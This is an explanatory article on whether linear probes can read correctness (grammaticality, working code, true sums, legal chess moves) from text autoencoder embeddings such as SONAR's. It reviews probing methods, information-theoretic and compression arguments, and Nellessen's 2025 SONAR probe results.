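# Does Correctness Emerge in Representations Trained Only for Reconstruction?

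## What does it mean for correctness to emerge from reconstruction?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress an input and rebuild it from the compressed form. Its encoder turns the input into a representation, which is a vector (a list of numbers). Researchers call a vector that represents a whole text an embedding. The decoder rebuilds the input from the vector. The training examples need no annotation because the target output is the input itself.

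Researchers have found that a simple classifier using only an autoencoder's vectors can sometimes distinguish grammatical sentences from scrambled ones, or working code from broken code. The autoencoder received no labels marking which inputs were correct. The distinction may have emerged as a by-product of learning to rebuild text, but it could also have come from the test examples, the classifier or some other part of the training.

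Here, "emerge" means only that a network acquired some structure that nobody labelled for it, though in machine learning the word is also used for abilities that appear abruptly during training or as models grow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes earlier examples of such unlabelled structure. In the mid-2010s, researchers inspected the neurons of recurrent text models by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

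### Encoder, bottleneck, decoder

A text autoencoder splits a sentence such as "The dog chased the ball" into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its encoder computes a vector for each one. A pooling step, often a plain average, merges these into a single vector, called the bottleneck, which has the same length however long the sentence is. The decoder then writes the text out one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the bottleneck vector and the tokens so far.

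The reconstruction loss measures how badly the copy went. For each token of the original, take the probability that the decoder gave to that token, take the logarithm, flip the sign, and add up the results:

loss = −[ln p(The) + ln p(dog) + ln p(chased) + ln p(the) + ln p(ball)]

If the decoder gives each of the five words a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.53. If it gives "chased" a probability of 0.01 and the other four words stay at 0.9, the loss rises to about 5.0. Over millions of sentences, training adjusts the weights of both parts to lower the loss.

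The reconstruction loss has no term for grammar. If the input is "Ball the chased dog the", the target is the same string, so a decoder that rearranged the words into grammatical English would have a higher loss than one that copied them exactly.

SONAR, a text encoder and decoder from Meta, is built this way. In *SONAR*, Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) describe one encoder for 200 languages and a decoder that receives only a single vector for the whole sentence. The vector has 1,024 entries, according to *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024). The copies are good but not exact. In the paper's example, the decoder keeps the meaning but changes some of the wording, so a professor who "cautioned" that research was in its "early days" becomes one who "warned" that it was in its "early stages".

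Other text autoencoders lose much more. In a test in the *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, the input named the models SONAR, T5 Bottleneck and Text2Vec. An autoencoder built on T5, an older Google language model, returned "SONAR2, TomatoBox, and Text4Loaded", which is nonsense but still a grammatical list. A decoder trained on a lot of ordinary text can produce fluent English from a vector that has lost the content, and Duquenne and colleagues warn that a decoder may restore information from its own language modelling and not from the embedding. Fluent output is therefore poor evidence that the vector holds anything about grammar, and finding out requires examining the vector itself.

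### The probe

The usual tool for that is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a frozen representation, meaning that the network's weights stay fixed while the probe learns. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers, since a probe takes a reading at some point in the network without disturbing it.

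To probe for grammaticality, a researcher collects sentences, makes a scrambled version of each, and labels the originals 1 and the scrambles 0. The frozen encoder turns every text into a vector z. The researcher then fits a logistic regression, which has one weight for each entry of the vector and a constant b:

p(grammatical) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z + b)))

Here w·z is the sum of the vector's entries, each multiplied by its weight. If w·z + b is above zero, the probe outputs "grammatical". Fitting w and b is a convex problem, so it cannot end in a poor local solution. The probe is judged on examples that were not used to fit it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a typical split, with 80% of the examples for fitting and 20% for testing. With equal numbers of both classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Many papers instead report the AUC, which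 is the probability that the probe scores a random correct example above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

A linear probe like this one can only draw a flat boundary through the space of vectors. If it succeeds, the property lies roughly along one direction, and a very simple reader can extract it. This is a stronger finding than that the information is present, which is trivially true of any lossless code. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and an image file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person could recognize the danger only from the picture.

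### Well-formedness, rule validity and truth

"Correct" covers at least three properties, and a network could easily carry one of them without the others.

A sentence or piece of code is well-formed if it follows its language's grammar or syntax. "The dog chased the ball" is well-formed, but "Ball the chased dog the" and code with a missing bracket are not.

Rule validity means obeying the rules of the system that the notation describes. A chess game record may use correct notation and still contain a pawn that advances three squares. A Python function that divides by zero may parse without errors and then crash when it runs. To detect such faults, a reader has to know, at least approximately, what the symbols do.

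A sentence is true when it describes things as they are. "The result of 7 + 5 is 12" and "The result of 7 + 5 is 13" are equally grammatical and nearly identical in wording, but only the first is true.

Some cases fall between these. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, which probed sentence encoders for ten linguistic properties, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) replaced single nouns and verbs in sentences. In one result, a speaker wonders whether something "was real or a spoonful" (originally "ploy"). The sentence parses and breaks no particular rule, but it is odd. If the incorrect examples also happen to be odd, a probe that picks up oddness may look like a probe for any of the three properties above.

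### The text a network reads and the answer it gives

Much of the recent work on "correctness" inside language models concerns the model's own answers rather than the text it reads.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) distinguishes whether a program is correct from whether a language model's verdict on it is correct. The model reads a program and judges whether it works, and the researchers train a separate set of probes for each kind of correctness. If the program has a bug and the model calls it broken, the program is incorrect but the verdict is correct, so the same vector gets opposite labels in the two tasks.

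Hidden states can sometimes predict correctness before the model has stated an answer. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model's first attempt at a programming task would pass. Over 444 tasks it reached an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. Because the model had not yet written any code, the probe was predicting its chance of success, which presumably depends in good part on the task's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from slightly later, after the model had started its answer. Among 412 answers that had stated no conclusion within their first 48 tokens, hidden states predicted eventual correctness with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features. Only 45 of those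 answers were wrong, so this estimate is imprecise.

A single model can also have one kind of correctness without the other. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model could encode the right answer while generating a wrong one.

An autoencoder outputs only a copy of its input, so if the input is a false sum, a perfect output is the same false sum. For SONAR, correctness therefore always refers to the input text, and evidence about how language models represent their own answers does not carry over without further argument.

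### Emergent signal and supervised artefact

A probe for correctness needs labels, even if the network it examines was trained without them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) defines probes as supervised models, so somebody has to label which training examples are correct. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, distinguishes the dataset that trained the original network from a second dataset, annotated with the property of interest, that trains the probe. People often describe probe results of this kind as correctness found "without labels", but that phrase can apply only to the first dataset.

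Some methods that look less like classification also need labels. One technique in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* takes pairs of passing and failing programs, subtracts one hidden state from the other, and finds the main axis along which the differences vary. The researchers need labels to form the pairs and to decide which end of the axis means "passing". Burns and colleagues are a partial exception, because they found a direction for truth without truth labels. Their method relies on the logical consistency between a statement and its negation, as *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) explains, but a person still chose to build the data from statements and their negations.

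Correctness is an emergent signal if it is easier to read from the trained representation than from surface features or an untrained encoder, even though nobody used correctness labels to train that representation. Surface features include length, word counts and pairs of neighbouring words, and a classifier that gets only these is a surface baseline. An untrained encoder has the same architecture with random weights, and it can still make a probe more accurate. Alain and Bengio probed a small image classifier before training it and found that passing the images through its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

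Conneau and colleagues ran both comparisons on encoders that they had trained as autoencoders, on English sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament. In one of their tasks the probe had to tell intact sentences from sentences with two adjacent words swapped ("What you are doing out there?"), which is a test of well-formedness. Guessing gives 50%, human judges reached 98%, and a baseline that used only word pairs got 63.8%. The probe's accuracy, in per cent, depended heavily on the type of encoder:

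| Encoder | Random weights | Trained as an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, last state only | 49.8 | 62.0 |
| Recurrent, maximum over all states | 70.6 | 71.9 |
| Convolutional | 62.0 | 71.9 |

For the recurrent encoder that keeps only its last state, training helped a lot, and the result still falls short of counting word pairs. The recurrent encoder that takes the maximum over all states beats the word pairs comfortably, but it did so before it had learned anything, and training added 1.3 points. Only the convolutional encoder clears both bars by a decent margin, which is what an emergent signal should look like. Anyone who saw just the right-hand column would have drawn the wrong conclusion about two encoders out of three. (The probes here had a hidden layer, so they were not linear, and all the encoders started from ready-made word vectors, so "random weights" does not mean a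 blank slate.)

A supervised artefact, the opposite of an emergent signal, is a probe result that comes from labels, the way the examples were built, or indirect supervision rather than from the reconstruction objective. Indirect supervision is information about correctness that enters training without explicit labels, for instance through paired translations, clean targets, filtered data or rewards.

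In the same study, for example, Conneau and colleagues trained some encoders to output parse trees produced by an automatic parser, which they had also used to label several of the probing tasks. One of these encoders scored 95.1% at identifying whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, above their estimated human ceiling of 88%. The encoder had learned to reproduce the parser's mistakes, and the researchers say its high scores on these tasks are probably an artefact.

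A result can meet the definition of an emergent signal and still be an artefact. Beating both baselines shows that training added something to the representation, but not which part of the training added it.

### The SONAR result and its rival explanations

In 2025, researchers trained logistic-regression probes on SONAR embeddings to distinguish working Python functions from broken ones and grammatical sentences from scrambled ones. Test accuracy was above 90% on both tasks. The probes did worse on addition, and in chess they detected a weak signal for illegal moves and none for the position on the board.

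If reconstruction did not produce the high scores, they have three other possible sources.

The way the incorrect texts were written or generated may have left a pattern in them that has nothing to do with correctness. For example, if most of the broken functions contain a division by zero, a probe can do well by detecting a zero after a slash. Conneau and colleagues mention a similar problem with a benchmark for logical entailment, on which merely checking for negation words gave good accuracy.

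The probe trains on labelled data, so with enough capacity and data it could learn the distinction by itself from a representation that holds little more than the identity of the words. Hewitt and Liang ask whether high accuracy means that the representation encodes the structure or that the probe has just learned the task.

SONAR learned from more than reconstruction. Duquenne and colleagues started from the weights of an existing translation model and trained further on a mixture of objectives: translating sentences, pulling the embeddings of translated pairs together, and denoising, in which the network receives a damaged sentence and has to return the clean one. Denoising is a form of reconstruction, but its targets are always clean, so it gives the network a good deal of information about how damaged and clean text differ. Translation is further from copying, since the decoder has to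 produce a proper sentence in another language. Either objective could teach an encoder something about well-formedness that plain copying would not.

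## Why would reconstruction encode correctness, and why might it not?

### If the copy is exact, the information is there

Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds every text exactly. Let X be the text, Z its representation and Y the label "correct" or "incorrect". The mutual information I(Y;X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, computing on data cannot raise its mutual information with anything else. The encoder computes Z from X, so I(Y;Z) cannot be larger than I(Y;X). But the decoder computes X back from Z, so I(Y;X) cannot be larger than I(Y;Z) either. Hence:

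I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X)

If half of the texts are correct and the wording determines which ones, both sides equal 1 bit. The vector for "The result of 7 + 5 is 13" contains everything needed to find the mistake, simply because it contains the sentence.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved the same equality for BERT, a Google language model that computes a vector for each word in its context. Their proof assumes only that no two sentences receive the same vectors, so it does not require a working decoder. They consider this assumption mild because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, though they ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Vectors drawn at random would also meet the assumption, so the mere presence of information about correctness cannot distinguish a trained encoder from an untrained one.

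The equality is only approximate for SONAR because its copies are inexact. How much this matters depends on the kind of correctness. Swapping in a synonym doesn't change whether a sentence is grammatical, but one wrong digit can make a true sum false.

The theorem is also of little use for predicting what a real probe will find, as the measurements in the same paper show. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, a vector that reflects the context cannot hold less information about a word's part of speech than the bare word does. Yet they estimated more information for fastText in six of eleven languages. The largest gap, in Turkish, was 4.2% of the total uncertainty about part of speech. The BERT vectors held the information, but probes trained on a finite sample extracted less of it. They concluded that research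 on probing should focus on "ease of extraction" instead, though they had no rigorous definition of it.

### Information that a linear probe can use

They did mention one possible candidate. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a pile of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans and are worthless to anyone who cannot break the cipher. To capture the difference, Xu and colleagues fix a family V of permitted predictors and ask how well the best of them does:

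H_V(Y|Z) = the lowest average of −log2 f(y|z) that any predictor f in V can reach

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

Here f(y|z) is the probability the predictor gives the right label, and H_V(Y) is the score of the best predictor that ignores the input. If V contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only logistic regressions, it is the information a linear probe can use. With balanced labels, guessing scores 1 bit per example. A probe that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.47 bits, so the vector holds at least 0.53 bits of linearly usable information.

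Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Deciphering a message increases the usable information about its content, and an encoder could do the same for correctness. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high total information about a property but little that is linearly usable, if it encodes the property in a very nonlinear form. It also defines the usable information that a representation Z adds beyond another variable W. If W is sentence length and word counts, measuring this amounts to testing whether a probe beats a surface baseline.

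A representation can contain all the information needed to judge correctness without a linear probe being able to read correctness from it reliably. For example, an encoder could store all three numbers in sentences of the form "The result of a + b is c" perfectly, each as a magnitude along its own direction. The true sentences would then lie on the plane c − a − b = 0, with answers that are too high on one side and answers that are too low on the other. A linear probe has only one flat boundary, so it can separate the true sentences from the high answers or the low ones, but not both. If half the sentences are true and the errors fall evenly on either side, the best boundary classifies about 75% of sentences correctly. Logistic regression would do even worse, because the two kinds of error cancel out in its loss and the fitted weights are zero.

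An encoder can represent every number in a sum faithfully without making the sum's correctness readable. For that, it has to do the addition, compare the result with c and store the outcome. The reconstruction loss does not directly reward these steps, so any argument that the encoder learns them has to be indirect.

### The argument from compression

The usual argument for why reconstruction would encode correctness is that valid text follows consistent rules, so it is easier to compress and rebuild. *Investigating Internal Representations of Correctness* (Nellessen, 2025), the write-up of the SONAR probes, calls this the "Decoder Efficiency Hypothesis."

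Sums give a simple example of the saving. Suppose a and b range from 0 to 99, giving 199 possible answers, and half of the sentences are true. Once a and b are stored, only c remains. A scheme without arithmetic has to specify one of the 199 answers. A scheme that can add uses one bit to mark the sentence as true or false. If the sentence is true, the scheme computes c and stores nothing more, and if it is false, the scheme specifies one of the 198 wrong answers.

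without addition: log2 199 ≈ 7.6 bits

with addition: 1 + ½ × log2 198 ≈ 1 + 3.8 = 4.8 bits

The scheme that can add saves 2.8 bits per sentence, and its first bit is exactly what a probe for truth would look for.

The saving depends on how much of the training text obeys the rule. If 99% of the sums are true, the scheme with addition needs only about 0.16 bits on average and saves nearly 7.5. If the answers are random, it saves nothing. The incentive to learn addition is therefore strongest when nearly all the sums are true, but the flag is then almost constant and records very little.

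The same reasoning gives a bigger incentive to encode grammar. The words of "The dog chased the ball" have 60 distinguishable orders, ignoring capitals, and specifying one takes 5.9 bits. Only two of the orders are ordinary English (the other is "The ball chased the dog"), so a scheme that uses grammar needs 1 bit and saves 4.9. The number of possible orders rises steeply with sentence length, and nearly every sentence in a training corpus allows such a saving, while sums are rarer. If compression drives an encoder to represent correctness, it should represent well-formedness more clearly than arithmetic, and it should barely represent rules that seldom matter in the training text.

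There are two good replies to the argument. First, the reconstruction loss penalizes wrong tokens, not the length of the code, so a shorter code helps only if the vector is too small to hold everything. A large enough vector can store the digits of c directly. Second, even if each of the 1,024 entries in SONAR's vector could carry only one reliable bit, 2.8 bits would be about 0.3% of the total.

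The other reply is that the rule may end up in the decoder, as seems to have happened in the T5 autoencoder that returned fluent nonsense. If the decoder can order words by itself, the encoder can leave out most of the word order, and a probe of the vector alone will not detect the rule.

A short code may also be hard for a linear probe to read. The worked sum puts the flag by itself in first place only to make the sum easy to follow. A trained network could mix that bit with all the others without making the code longer. The better a file is compressed, the more it looks like random digits, which a linear probe is very poorly suited to read. Compression favors networks that use rules, but this alone doesn't imply that one direction in the vector separates correct from incorrect.

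### What the mathematics of autoencoders guarantees

Mathematicians can say exactly what training produces for two simple kinds of autoencoder, and neither result mentions correctness.

In the simplest autoencoder, the encoder and decoder are both linear and the loss is the squared error. Baldi and Hornik analysed this case in 1989. The best solution is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, as Balestriero and LeCun also note in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024). Dropping a direction increases the squared error by exactly the variance along it, so a network with room for K directions keeps the K with the greatest variance, whether or not they relate to correctness. A distinction that changes the input only slightly will be among the first lost when K is small.

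The other result concerns denoising autoencoders, which learn the repair task that SONAR's training also included. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, an earlier paper than the one with the thermometer comparison, worked out what an ideal network of this kind does. The damage is Gaussian noise with variance σ² on every entry of the input, and the loss is again the squared error. Many different clean inputs could have given rise to the same noisy one, and the best guess is their average, with the more common inputs counting for more. For very small noise, the best output r(x) is approximately

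r(x) ≈ x + σ² × (gradient of log p(x))

where p(x) is the density of the training data around x. The network moves each input a small step in the direction in which the data become more common. Take one-dimensional data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and noise with σ² = 0.01. For an input of 2, the best output is 2/1.01, or about 1.980. Dividing the shift of −0.0198 by 0.01 gives −1.98, and the true gradient at that point is −2. A network that has only ever repaired examples has thus picked up the shape of the distribution behind them.

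This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect something like correctness from reconstruction. Published text is mostly grammatical, so a gradient towards common text usually also points towards grammatical text. But density measures how typical an input is, not whether it is correct. The sentence in which something "was real or a spoonful" is grammatical but very rare. If a corpus repeats an error more often than its correction, the error has the higher density.

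The theorem also has a limited scope. According to *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), it holds only for vanishingly small Gaussian noise, squared error and continuous inputs, although later work generalised it. Text consists of separate tokens, and the usual ways of corrupting it, such as dropping or swapping words, are very different from adding a little Gaussian noise. The gradient shows which way the density rises but not how high it is. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, points out that the gradient can be zero at the bottom of a valley in the density as well as at a peak. The size of the reconstruction error doesn't provide this missing information, since Alain and Bengio found that their result contradicts the older reading of that error as a measure of how improbable an input is. Finally, the gradient appears in the difference between output and input,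 whereas a probe examines the code in the middle, which the theorem doesn't cover.

There is an argument that denoising should make incorrectness harder to read from the code. In Alain and Bengio's account, the noise pushes the network to respond as little as possible to changes in the input, while the reconstruction error forces it to respond to differences between real examples. The network therefore becomes sensitive to the ways real examples differ and mostly insensitive to changes that lead away from real data, such as scrambling a sentence. If the encoder repaired scrambled sentences perfectly, it would give each one the same vector as its clean original, and no probe could separate the two. The vectors would differ if the encoder left the repair to the decoder. It is unclear from the theory which of these a real text autoencoder does.

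### Reconstruction can neglect the useful features

Balestriero and LeCun measured how much the preference for high variance hurts image classification. They split the images in TinyImagenet, a standard collection, into components ordered by how much of the pixel variation each one explains, then trained a classifier to name the object from only some of the components. It reached 45% accuracy with the top components, which explain 90% of the variance, and 55% with the bottom components, which explain only 20%. Most of the variation a model must capture to reconstruct an image well is apparently of little use for identifying what is in it.

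An autoencoder with enough capacity eventually learns the low-variance components, but it learns them last and much more slowly. Its reconstructions look good long before it learns the useful features. Balestriero and LeCun attribute the slow learning to the variance in natural images, which falls exponentially from one component to the next.

Their most telling experiment on whether reconstruction quality reveals what a vector contains compared pairs of autoencoders with the same architecture. One learned only to rebuild its images, while the other also had a small classifier attached to its code during training. The two reached the same reconstruction error on both training images and new ones, but for a given error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Both linear and nonlinear probes showed a gap. So codes that allow equally good reconstruction can differ in how easy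 it is to read the object from them, and in this case training with labels made it easier.

Corrupting images in some ways during training can take the place of labels. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, in the linear case, hiding patches of the image can bring reconstruction closer to classification. They also proved that Gaussian noise, which the theorem about density depends on, has no effect on classification. But the best patch size varied between datasets, and most forms of masking did harm on one dataset where reconstruction and classification already agreed.

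It is unclear how much of this carries over to text. Much of the variance in a photograph comes from the background, and a sentence has no real equivalent. The loss also penalizes errors in word order, since a decoder that swaps two words gets both positions wrong. An autoencoder therefore has to keep nearly all the information that determines whether a sentence is well formed. It also has to keep the digits of a sum, but the loss does not penalize it for failing to encode that they do not add up. The warning from images therefore applies more to truth and rule validity than to grammar.

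Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, argue that the problem is less reconstruction itself than how researchers set it up. They simulate a system with four hidden numbers that evolve smoothly over time (the signal) and four others that also vary over time (the interference). The network receives only a 20-channel mixture of the two and compresses it into four numbers. They then test whether a linear probe can recover the signal from those four numbers.

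As the interference grew, the probe's score on an ordinary autoencoder fell to about zero. JEPA, which predicts the next representation instead of rebuilding the input, kept a high score. Untrained random projections also beat the autoencoder, so training for reconstruction had made the signal harder to read. A trained encoder can therefore do better or worse than one with random weights.

Potapov and colleagues then looked at the principal components and found that the signal was intact. At high interference, the first four components held the noise and the next four held the signal. The autoencoder had room for only four, so it kept the noise, as the theory of linear autoencoders predicts. To fix this, they enlarged the code and added a gate. The network reconstructs the input from the whole code, while the gate selects the four entries that best predict the next time step. This model matched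 or beat JEPA except when there was no interference.

The paper's conclusion that it is premature to dismiss reconstruction is right for the toy system. But that system is entirely linear, and scores varied a good deal between runs. The repair also depends on an added prediction objective, which picks out the signal because the signal is the more predictable part in this system. If a text autoencoder trained with several objectives shows a readable correctness signal, this experiment is a reason to suspect first that the signal comes from the objectives other than reconstruction.

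The compression argument depends on a tight bottleneck, because an encoder with spare capacity saves nothing by using rules, but small, low-variance features survive only if the bottleneck is wide enough to keep them. An encoder's bottleneck might fall in a range that meets both conditions, though nobody has shown that it must.

### A test with contradictory answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, directly tested whether pressure to compress favours correct answers. The study used ordinary language models rather than autoencoders. These models are trained to predict the next token, and a model that gives the actual next token a higher probability can compress the text into fewer bits.

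Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on step-by-step solutions to 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so neither kind was more frequent. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random, for example 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

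In the addition example, random wrong answers take extra bits to encode because the model has to store each one separately. Wrong answers from a consistent rule take no more bits than right ones, because the model can compute them once it has the rule. If compression drives the preference for correct answers, models should favor them when trained on the corpus with random errors and show no preference when trained on the one with consistent errors.

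The usual way to measure such a preference is to compare the correct solution with one wrong solution and count how often the model gives the correct one the higher probability. Krestnikov shows that this count is biased. If the error could take ten forms, a model with no preference might give 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each of the wrong ones, and it would win every comparison. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced, about 12 per problem on average:

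share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible errors)

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in the corpus gets exactly 50%, no matter how many forms the error can take. The results are percentages averaged over four training runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: pairwise accuracy | Random errors: summed share | One false rule: summed share |
|---|---|---|---|
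| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

Every model appears to strongly prefer correct answers on the pairwise measure, but only the largest prefers them to random errors on the summed share, and by nine points rather than 37. A second corpus with a different generator gave 59.4% at the same size, and the preference there already appeared at 12 million parameters.

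Small models spread probability over solutions absent from their training data, and the measure counts this against the correct answer. Their low shares therefore do not mean that they favor errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related set of sums with no errors, where the share should be 100%, the largest model reached 99.7% and the smallest only 64.1%.

When the wrong solutions followed a single false rule, models of every size showed no preference for the correct ones. They chose the correct solution slightly less than 50% of the time, mostly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter. With solutions of equal length, the rates ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%. Models also did not favour original Wikipedia paragraphs over versions in which Krestnikov had replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". Frequency mattered a lot. With four consistently false solutions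 for every correct one, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

So far the pattern is what the compression argument predicts. Krestnikov then ran two experiments to show that compression was the cause, but neither did.

The first used several false rules at once and picked one at random for each wrong solution. With ten rules, a model needs another 3.3 bits per wrong solution to record which rule applies, so the preference for the truth should grow with the number of rules. Going from one rule to two raised pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79%, and an earlier version of the paper presented this increase as its main evidence. But the summed share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and with ten rules it was 38.7%. The apparent effect came entirely from splitting the probability of wrong solutions among more of them.

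The second experiment used a single false rule and varied its length. The rule multiplied two numbers correctly and then added an offset from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. A longer table takes more bits to store, so compression should favour the correct answer more strongly. In the largest model, however, the summed share did not increase with table length (55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%). The one-entry table was also an exception to the main finding, because the correct answer came out ahead at every model size even though adding a constant is about as consistent as a false rule can be. Krestnikov notes that this rule makes only one step wrong and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but has no tested explanation.

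A third experiment, on models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, did shift the preference by varying how the corpora chose the error for each problem. The scoring always used the same family of possible errors. When the choice was random, the correct share was between 54.5% and 56.8%. When it depended on one visible digit, so that a model could learn to predict it, the share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. A choice that followed a fixed formula too hard for the models to learn gave much the same results as a random one. The preference therefore seems to depend on whether a model can learn to predict the error, not on how short the rule behind it is.

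Even that result needs careful interpretation. In the learnable case, the correct answer still beat the specific error in the corpus in 65.1% of comparisons at 474 million parameters. The problems also differed between the corpora, and a share below 50% can mean that a model is worse at the mathematics rather than that it favors the error. Krestnikov, the sole author, withdrew three claims from the paper's first version and now treats compression as motivation, not as a mechanism that the experiments measured.

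This evidence is indirect for autoencoders in two ways. First, Krestnikov measured the probabilities that the models gave to their outputs and did not probe their internal vectors. A readable direction for correctness could exist in these models without a preference for correct outputs, or the reverse. Second, a next-token model has to work out the answer from the problem, so learning the mathematics helps it. An autoencoder's decoder also writes one token at a time, but it starts from a vector that already contains the answer, right or wrong. A nine-point preference for the truth could affect the decoder's copy only where that vector leaves the answer unclear.

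## What did probes find in the SONAR text encoder?

Samuel Nellessen had about four days to run the SONAR probes during the final week of ARENA 5.0, an AI safety training course. He published the results in August 2025. A month later, another participant described other properties of the same embeddings in *Investigating representations in the embedding in SONAR text*.

For nearly every kind of text, Nellessen encoded correct and incorrect examples, plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with PCA, and fitted a logistic regression to tell the classes apart. PCA ignores the labels, so separate clusters on the plot mean that correctness, or something correlated with it, is among the largest differences between the examples. The regression uses the labels, so it can also find a direction along which the embeddings vary very little.

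| Task | Incorrect examples | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | The same sentences with their words jumbled | 94 | 93 |
| Addition | Sums with a random number as the answer | 80 | 76 |
| Subtraction and multiplication | As for addition | No figure | Below chance |
| Python functions | Functions that fail with an error | 98 | 96 |
| Chess legality | Random games with illegal moves added | No figure | Weak, better with more illegal moves |
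| Chess board state | None (the probe predicts facts about the position) | No figure | No better than the majority class |

### Grammar

Nellessen first compared grammatical sentences with random text, and the two formed clearly separate clusters on the PCA plot. He did not trust this result, because random text differs from ungrammatical text in much more than grammar. He then jumbled the words of each grammatical sentence so that both classes contained the same words. The clear separation disappeared, but the regression still classified 93% of the test sentences correctly.

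This was the best control in the study, and it also shows how little we can conclude from a PCA plot. The plot shows only two of 1,024 dimensions, and a linear probe can detect properties that are invisible in those two. *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes* (Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar, 2022) similarly advises against using plots made with t-SNE, another method for drawing such vectors in two dimensions, to decide whether a representation contains a feature.

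Nellessen also reports that the weights fitted on English still worked on sentences in other languages, but he does not name the languages or give accuracies. He takes the transfer as a sign that SONAR has learned syntactic patterns common to many languages, rather than the rules of each one.

There is a simpler explanation for much of this. *Investigating representations in the embedding in SONAR text* compares the embeddings of about 300 English sentences with those of their Spanish translations. Each pair differed by nearly the same small vector v. If z is the English embedding, a probe's score for the Spanish one is therefore roughly

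w·(z + v) + b = (w·z + b) + w·v

This is the English score plus a constant. If the constant is small, any probe fitted on English will carry over to Spanish, even one that reads sentence length or topic. So the transfer shows that languages share a space in SONAR, which its training on translations encouraged, but it is weak evidence that the direction represents grammar. The comparison covered only ordinary sentences, so it doesn't explain why jumbled sentences should also line up across languages, which is the more interesting part of Nellessen's result.

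### Sums

For arithmetic, Nellessen used sentences of the form "The result of X + Y is Z", where Z was either the right answer or a random number. The 76% on addition is close to the 75% that a linear probe could reach from the sizes of the three numbers alone, in the example from the previous section. But that kind of probe would accept all the true sums and make mistakes only on false ones. Nellessen's probe rejected some true sums, and its scores for true sums form two peaks. He attributes the result to patterns in the training data rather than arithmetic.

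The below-chance scores for subtraction and multiplication are odd. With 100 test sentences, half of them true, guessing gives a score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so chance would easily explain a score slightly under 50%.

A score far below 50% would suggest a problem with the setup. For example, each subtraction might appear once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and a random split might put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. The two embeddings would be nearly identical, so a probe that had memorised the first would give the second the same label, which would be wrong. Nellessen doesn't report the scores or the split, so it is unclear whether anything like this happened.

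### Python functions

The Python functions had uniform names, so the name could not reveal the label. The working ones did simple things like printing "Hello World" or adding an entry to a dictionary. The broken ones divided by zero, contained syntax errors or failed in some other way, so the task mixes well-formedness with rule validity.

The probe reached the study's highest accuracy on code, and the PCA plot showed clean clusters. In the grammar experiment, however, clusters appeared when the two classes contained different text and vanished once Nellessen matched the words. He did not match the code in the same way, so the probe may have separated functions by what they do rather than by whether they work.

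### Chess

Nellessen generated random chess games in PGN, the standard notation for recording games ("1. e4 e5 2. Nf3"), then introduced illegal moves. He chose random games because SONAR was very unlikely to have seen them in training, so common sequences of moves would help little. The legal and illegal games did not separate clearly on the PCA plot. The probe detected a weak signal, and its accuracy rose with the number of illegal moves.

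Probe accuracy grows with the number of illegal moves in a game. If SONAR's encoder tracked the board reliably, one illegal move would be enough to mark the whole game as invalid. The pattern fits better with a weak cue at each illegal move, such as an unusual sequence of characters, with the cues adding up when SONAR averages over the tokens. But a noisy record of the board could also produce this pattern.

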